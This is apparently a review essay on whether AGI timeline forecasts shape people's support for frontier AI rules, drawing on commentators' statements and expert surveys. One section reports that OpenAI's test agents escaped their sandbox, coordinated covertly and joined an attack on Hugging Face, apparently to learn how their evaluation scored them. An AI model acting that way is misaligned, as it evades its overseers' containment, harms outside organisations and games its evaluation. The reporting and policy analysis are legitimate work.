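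He still opposed any system in which officials decide which models the public may use. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had confirmed his warning that President Trump's June order on voluntary testing amounted to involuntary licensing. The government had revoked public access to one Anthropic model and had apparently asked OpenAI to limit another to a small set of American companies. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. In another passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, he argued that each week of delay is expensive for the developer because a frontier model earns good margins for only a few months before competitors catch up.

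The essay is dated 26 June, eight days after Ball announced in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that he would join OpenAI, which made one of the restricted models. The job explains little of his dislike of licensing, since he had defended open models against regulation for years, but it may explain some of his interest in developers' margins. He says OpenAI has no control over what he writes in the newsletter, except where litigation or confidential plans are involved.

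Ball leads the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wrote that a "small but serious" category of risks needs collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible. His view of the danger had also shifted. In 2025 he had said that a model turning against humanity "just doesn't sound right", although he gave it some small probability. In 2026 he wrote that people were right to worry about superintelligent AI "untethered" from human control, and that anyone who thought decentralisation solved everything was ignoring risks that should be clear by now. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face.

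### OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems that had taken place from 11 to 13 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report on the incident. The agents ran on models that OpenAI was testing internally, and they had escaped their sandbox onto the open internet.

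METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying to find out how the evaluation scored them more than to steal the answers.

The incident triggered no duty under SB 53. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), it fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI disclosed its part voluntarily. On 21 August the company asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's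 development. Constantin writes that no major AI lab had called for changes to the law before.

The size of the reversal depends on what OpenAI opposed earlier. Constantin describes SB 53 as a law the company once fought, but Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024. That date fits SB 1047 better, since SB 53 became law in 2025. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), opponents of SB 1047 such as OpenAI, Google and Meta predicted that regulating how companies develop models, rather than the harms from their use, would hamper innovation. Two years later OpenAI was asking for regulation of the development process, at least with regard to break-ins.

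It also stopped arguing, for now, that only the federal government should make such rules. According to Engadget, it said in a statement that without a federal framework, the states were laying the foundation for a possible national standard.

On the strictness scale used earlier, the request is still milder than SB 1047, because it covers monitoring and security but leaves out the general duty of care. OpenAI could have accepted something like it in 2024 and still fought SB 1047. The request would also add little burden for OpenAI, which has already been embarrassed and will have to monitor its agents more closely whatever California does. A law would make its rivals do the same.

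Sam Altman already expected AGI soon in 2024, when OpenAI fought SB 1047, so a change in his forecast doesn't explain the request. The incident is relevant to the timeline argument's second premise, that systems well short of AGI cannot do the kind of harm that would justify rules. It doesn't refute that premise, because stealing confidential data is far less serious than the mass casualties SB 1047 was about. But the agents showed initiative and coordination that many critics had not expected until the distant future.

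Ball's part in the request is unclear. It came from OpenAI's Global Affairs team, a lobbying operation separate from his own team, whose remit includes proposals for legislation. The day before, he had launched his team's blog with a post that mentions the incident only briefly.

### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is as skeptical of short timelines as anyone who opposes frontier rules. He called the scenario *AI 2027* a work of fiction. His 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* reprints a passage he wrote in the summer of 2025, which says that timelines of two or three years "don't even pass the sniff test". He lists unsolved weaknesses in language models, including unreliable reasoning, no stable model of the world, and trouble with unfamiliar situations. Some of the list is now out of date. He was hard-pressed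 to find any field in which language models truly acted without human intervention, a claim that is difficult to maintain after the events at Hugging Face.

Unlike most people with long timelines, he thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, because "Even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot." LeCun has given a similar range of dates but regards most frontier rules as unnecessary or harmful.

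Marcus thinks forecasts affect policy through hype. In his account, people who warned that AGI was imminent gave the AI companies free publicity, made them rich, and convinced the American government that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He says officials then started to use unreliable systems in war, where mistakes could cause thousands or even millions of deaths. Such a catastrophe would come from the incompetence of AI that falls well short of AGI. A law like SB 1047 would do little to prevent it, since the risk comes from how an army uses the model. Marcus names no frontier rule in the essay, so his place on the strictness scale is unknown.

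His position is coherent in the decision model. With the invented figures used earlier, a person whose median forecast for AGI is 20 years away sees about a 16% chance of it arriving during a five-year rule, which isn't enough reason by itself to accept the rule. If the same person also sees a 1% chance of catastrophe from weaker systems, and the rule removes the same share of that risk, the total passes the threshold for accepting it. Two people who both expect AGI to be distant can therefore disagree about the rule because their estimates of the risk from weaker systems differ by one percentage point.

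### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, has moved his forecast in both directions. *AI 2027*, which his group published in April 2025, gave 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding. By January 2026 he and his co-authors had moved that milestone to the early 2030s and superintelligence to around 2034, according to tportal, a Croatian news site relaying a Guardian report. Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his own dates were already later than 2027 when it was published.

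Others' forecasts shifted as his did. Wiblin describes how short timelines became popular in the AI world in early 2025, after o1 and o3, and how by the end of the year forecasts were longer than they had been before reasoning models. The revisions of April 2026 followed, and in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, he and his colleagues all forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. As recently as April he had expected an automated software engineer, an easier milestone, in mid-2028, so his forecast has clearly shortened. His colleague Eli Lifland forecast the superhuman researcher throughout, and moved his median from about 2030 to 2027.

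There is no sign that his support for restrictions weakened while his dates were later. In November 2025 he and Lifland were among the forecasters who joined Narayanan and Kapoor in backing transparency and independent audits, and in July 2026 *AI 2040* favored a deal to delay superintelligence. In November 2026 the group wrote that if the superhuman researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The press account of the January revision doesn't cover his policy views, so the evidence of his views when his dates were latest is indirect.

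Kokotajlo pushed his AGI forecast back by several years and still wanted restrictions. That is weak evidence that his dates never mattered to his policy views, and the skeptics' continued opposition is weak evidence about theirs for the same reason, which the decision model illustrates. If he puts the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 50% (an invented figure) and shares the first skeptic's other numbers, he should accept a costly rule as long as AGI has more than a 5% chance of arriving while the rule is in force. For a five-year rule, his median forecast would have to be nearly 70 years away before he should change his mind. A move from 2027 to 2034 falls far short of that. Similarly, a skeptic's move from 2066 to 2046 can leave the chance of AGI arriving during the rule below the threshold for supporting it.

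His date seems to affect how drastic a measure he asks for and how soon. The November statement is conditional on 2027. An industry-wide pause within months makes little sense for someone who expects the danger in 2034, but audits make sense for either date. Zvi Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

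Many people lengthened their forecasts in late 2025, and a fuller test would count how many of them also became less insistent on AI rules. If almost none did, forecast dates probably matter less to safety advocates than they claim.

### Where everyone stands

The table covers people and companies whose forecasts or policy views bear on the question. The people in it talk to journalists, publish essays or run large companies, and some were included because they changed their minds or refused to, so percentages calculated from it would not represent any wider group. "None on record" means that no dated statement has turned up.

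No skeptic in the table has clearly shortened their AGI forecast while still opposing frontier rules. Chollet has shortened his forecast, LeCun still opposes the rules, and Cowen comes closest to doing both.

| Person or company | AGI forecast | View of frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Earlier after o1; size of the shift unknown | Changed in part: opposed SB 1047, supported SB 53, still rejects licensing |
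| OpenAI | Already short in 2024; no relevant shift | Changed after the Hugging Face break-in: opposed SB 1047, wants SB 53 strengthened |
| Anthropic | Already short in 2024; no relevant shift | Changed after amendments: first thought SB 1047 too early, then gave it measured support |
| Dan Hendrycks | None on record | Became stricter after companies blocked narrow rules; now wants an indefinite pause |
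| Daniel Kokotajlo | Later by January 2026, earlier by November | Favours restrictions throughout; more urgent in November |
| Eli Lifland | Earlier: about 2030 to 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher | Backed transparency and audits in November 2025; wanted a pause or slowdown a year later |
| Gary Marcus | Rejects short timelines; no shift on record | Wants much more work on AI safety; names no rule |
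| Toby Ord | Median of 2038, very wide range; no shift on record | Wants preparation, wary of rules tailored to today's AI |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Expect effects to unfold over decades; no shift | Support transparency and audits, reject nonproliferation |
| Andrew Ng | Decades away; no shift on record | Opposed SB 1047; prefers rules on uses |
| Jeremy Howard | None on record | Opposed SB 1047; prefers rules on uses |
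| Yann LeCun | No shortening that his public statements confirm | Opposed throughout |
| François Chollet | Earlier: about ten years away to about five, and earlier again in September 2026 | None on record |
| Ege Erdil | 2045 for remote work, earlier than in 2023 | None on record |
| Bryan Caplan | Lost a bet about exams; no AGI date on record | None on record |
| Tyler Cowen | Declared o3 to be AGI in April 2025; no earlier date on record | Opposed a pause in 2023, warned against brakes in 2026 |
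| James Pethokoukis | "Sooner rather than later" in 2026; no earlier date on record | Dismissed the plan to delay superintelligence |
| Max Hodak | Says today's models are AGI; no earlier date on record | Rejects a pause; view of milder rules not on record |
| David Sacks | None on record | Opposes a federal department that approves models |
| Scott Aaronson | None on record | Supported SB 1047 |
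| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly less likely than not | Wants stricter rules than the July FRONTIER Act |

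## What studies of groups show

Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of people, so their results depend less on who is famous or writes essays. To test whether people's AGI forecasts affect their views on frontier AI rules, researchers would have to ask the same people about both before and after some of the forecasts changed. No study found so far does all of this, but several do part of it.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

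Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016, using nearly identical questions. The group asks them when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a higher bar than AGI. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, respondents had to judge when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted them. AI Impacts also asks whether society should give AI safety research more priority.

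| Survey | Researchers analysed | Year with a 50% chance | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Just under half |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 70% |
| December 2024, published in September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 72% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) provides the baseline, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, has the newest figures. AI Impacts first reported the forecast from its 2022 survey as 2059 and later as 2060.

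Researchers' forecast date for AGI barely changed from 2016 to 2022, while the share who wanted more safety research rose by about 20 points. Over the following year, the date moved 13 years earlier and the share rose by one point. If earlier dates had made researchers keener on safety, the big rise should have come in 2023.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because respondents answer the safety question relative to the present. A researcher who wanted more safety research in 2022, saw the field grow and still wanted more in 2024 would give the same answer both times, despite wanting a higher level of research in 2024. AI Impacts also surveyed a different sample each time. In 2022 it invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), but by 2024 it was drawing on six publication venues.

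A steady share can hide a lot of individual change. Suppose 69 of 100 researchers want more safety research. Over the next year, ten of the others shorten their forecasts and come to want more too, while nine of the original 69 decide that safety has had enough attention. The share is now 70%, and the survey results would not show that ten people had changed their policy views along with their forecasts.

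A researcher can also want more safety research while opposing every frontier rule, since companies and universities can do that research without a new law. In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked a question closer to policy, about what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% after 2023, while the forecast date moved five years earlier.

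That is the strongest evidence in the series that forecast dates and policy attitudes move together, but four points is a small change, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power also rose, from 5% to 10%. Researchers may have wanted to slow down because they thought AI was more dangerous, regardless of when they expected it to arrive.

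Only about 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. The answers also date from two years ago, when reasoning models were new, so they don't reflect the coding agents and incidents of 2026.

Forecasts depend more on the wording of the question than on the year of the survey. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every occupation would be fully automatable, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. That gap is hard to explain because the two milestones have such similar definitions, and it is about three times as large as the shift in the forecast for high-level machine intelligence since 2016. People who give such different dates for nearly the same event probably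 don't base their views on what the law should be on one settled date.

Measuring forecasts in years remaining has also caused confusion here. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) describes the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because it had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only about two years earlier.

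### Asking the same researchers twice

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a rare follow-up survey of the same people, a small group who answered in 2016 and again in late 2019. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Over the same period, forecasts for several nearer milestones moved earlier.

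The Forecasting Research Institute has built a much larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made in summer 2025 with those they made in April and May 2026. They forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Over nine months of rapid progress, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that.

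That wave also included a question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

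Multiplying the experts' two medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If the yearly chance is constant until then, the chance of AGI during a five-year rule starting now is about 8%, below the 25% at which the decision model's first hypothetical skeptic would accept a rule. An expert on this panel who shared that skeptic's other estimates could move their AGI forecast several years earlier and still have no reason to support the rule.

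These forecasts may be too slow. The median expert expected the best model's 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, before the survey had closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting. It also found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a panel median is a poor guide to what any one skeptic believes.

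The published results from this panel cover predictions about AI's effects and government actions, but not what panelists think governments should do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists who expected governments to be slow to restrict new models argued that voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of state action. Someone could make that prediction whether or not they wanted governments to act.

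### Short dates without a call to slow down

In a small online poll from October 2026, the technology site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI timelines and slowing AI development, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% within three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI was here or at most five years away. Almost 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems.

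At least a quarter of the group had a short timeline and did not ask for a slowdown, even if everyone who did ask for one had a short timeline. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If this is the same poll with the two answers added together, the minimum overlap falls to perhaps a tenth of the group. The margin of error on a sample of 103 is also close to ten points either way.

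In the same poll, 52% of respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery, so at least 18% thought this and also put AGI within five years. This group agrees with LeCun that current methods are not enough, but expects the missing discovery to come quickly.

### What divides skeptics from the worried

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts contains a similar overlap. Field found that 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both, perhaps because they thought systems weaker than AGI could cause a catastrophe.

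Field also asked when people thought we should build AGI, but not when they expected it. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to think that risks were overstated, that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, and that people could always switch it off. His data can't show whether a person who changed their forecast would change any of these beliefs.

He thinks some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, since those who had never heard of its central ideas worried least. Only 21% were at least fairly familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. But the correlation between knowing that term and disagreeing that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who already worry are also more likely to read about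 safety, so the cause could run the other way.

Field also tested persuasion directly. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings and asked for their views before and after. One reading was a dramatic near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance, and the contrasting passages produced similar reactions. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each reading. With groups that small, a comparison between two readings would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on his five-point scale, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

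The Forecasting Research Institute gave its participants much longer to persuade each other. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried participants, all domain experts. As already mentioned, the skeptics put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the worried group put it at 20%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change those estimates most. A leading candidate was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that settling one of the best questions could be expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

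Neither group moved far towards the other. According to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), they disagreed mainly about the long-term future of AI and about which side had the burden of proof. A person who thinks the worried must prove their case before anyone restricts a technology needs strong evidence to support frontier rules, whenever they expect AGI, and most short-term evidence won't be strong enough.

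But timing did matter to these skeptics. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and widened the question to include a collapse in population or reported well-being, the skeptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30%, against 40% for the worried group. The broader definition of harm explains part of this near-agreement. The rest suggests that many of the skeptics expected severe harm eventually but doubted that it would come this century. An earlier AGI forecast should therefore raise their estimate of the risk by 2100, though the institute didn't ask whether it would make them support a law.

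IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study of a different panel, in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 AI risks over three rounds and saw each other's reasoning between rounds. They judged each of 18 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. If they are right, the timeline argument's second premise is doubtful, because the danger doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

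Two things greatly weaken that conclusion. First, the definition of a catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, and frontier rules do not address many of the 24 risks, such as inequality and disinformation. Second, the experts had made AI risk their work, so the panel was unlikely to include many skeptics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 99% of them had at least two years' professional experience of AI risk, and that only nine worked for a frontier AI company.

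### Public opinion

Surveys of the public link attitudes to policy views better than surveys of experts do. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, people who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more supportive of regulation. Political ideology made no measurable difference. If the same held for commentators, ideology would explain less of the skeptics' opposition than their critics suppose. It may not hold, though, because people who argue about AI policy for a living are likely to be more ideological than the average respondent.

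Americans also said that AGI was very close. In the 2023 surveys behind *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the median respondent who thought AGI would ever arrive put it two years away. The median for "human-level AI", a nearly equivalent term, was five years. The public widely supported slowdowns and regulation, which is consistent with short timelines leading to support for rules. But respondents had probably given little thought to their dates, since these depended so much on the term used. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public expected slower progress on METR's tasks than the experts did, but was also less likely to think AI would be good for the country.

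*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses 1,099 responses from the same American project to examine support for slowing or banning advanced AI. It tests trust and perceived risk as predictors of that support, but not people's AGI timelines. The data are public, so anyone could check whether respondents with the shortest timelines were the most supportive of a slowdown.

### Corrected facts and unchanged attitudes

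No experiment has been found in which researchers randomly gave people an earlier or later AGI date and then asked about regulation. In similar experiments on other subjects, political psychologists have often found that people accept a factual correction but keep the attitude their earlier belief seemed to support.

During the 2016 American presidential campaign, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood ran two experiments with fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made in his convention speech and in a debate. They report in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020) that the fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on what people thought of Trump.

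Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin report seven experiments over 11 years in which giving people the correct figure lowered their estimates but did little to change their attitudes toward immigration. The researchers suggest that the exaggerated estimates may be a result of the attitudes instead of a cause.

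The same could be true of AGI forecasts. A researcher who already dislikes frontier AI rules may find late dates easier to believe and repeat. In that case, evidence for an earlier date would not change their opposition.

These experiments apply only partly to experts. The participants learned one fact from a stranger and answered questions minutes later. A researcher who shortens an AGI forecast usually does so over months, because of evidence from their own field, and has time to work out what follows. Trump's supporters also had many reasons to like him that were unrelated to his false claim, so they could accept the correction and still support him without inconsistency. A commentator who has written that rules are premature because AGI is far away has more to explain if they shorten their forecast and still oppose the rules. But experts also know more arguments than most voters do, so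 they can more easily replace the one they have lost.

### Two tests that researchers could run

Researchers could test, without deceiving anyone, whether people's AGI dates affect their support for AI rules. They could tell half of the participants that AI experts give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, and the other half that the same survey puts the full automation of every occupation at 2098, both of which are true. They would then ask everyone for their own AGI date and whether they would support the text of SB 1047. If the information changed people's dates but not their answers on SB 1047, that would be good evidence that few people's views on the bill depended on their timeline.

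Only a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can show what happens when people revise their own forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs one, so it could ask participants about a fixed rule every year. The difficulty is finding enough skeptics whose forecasts have shortened. Under the chances assumed earlier that a skeptic stays opposed, about 32 of 40 such skeptics would still oppose the rule if one in five had based their opposition on their earlier timeline, and about 24 would if three in five had. With 15 skeptics, the figures would be 12 and 9, which are too close to tell apart.

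About 40 of the 264 people in the institute's comparison raised their forecast of AI's importance by more than one point in nine months. Only those who opposed the rule at the start are relevant here, and they might be a third of the 40. To study enough of them, the institute would need a panel about three times as large, or would have to wait a few years for more people to change their forecasts.
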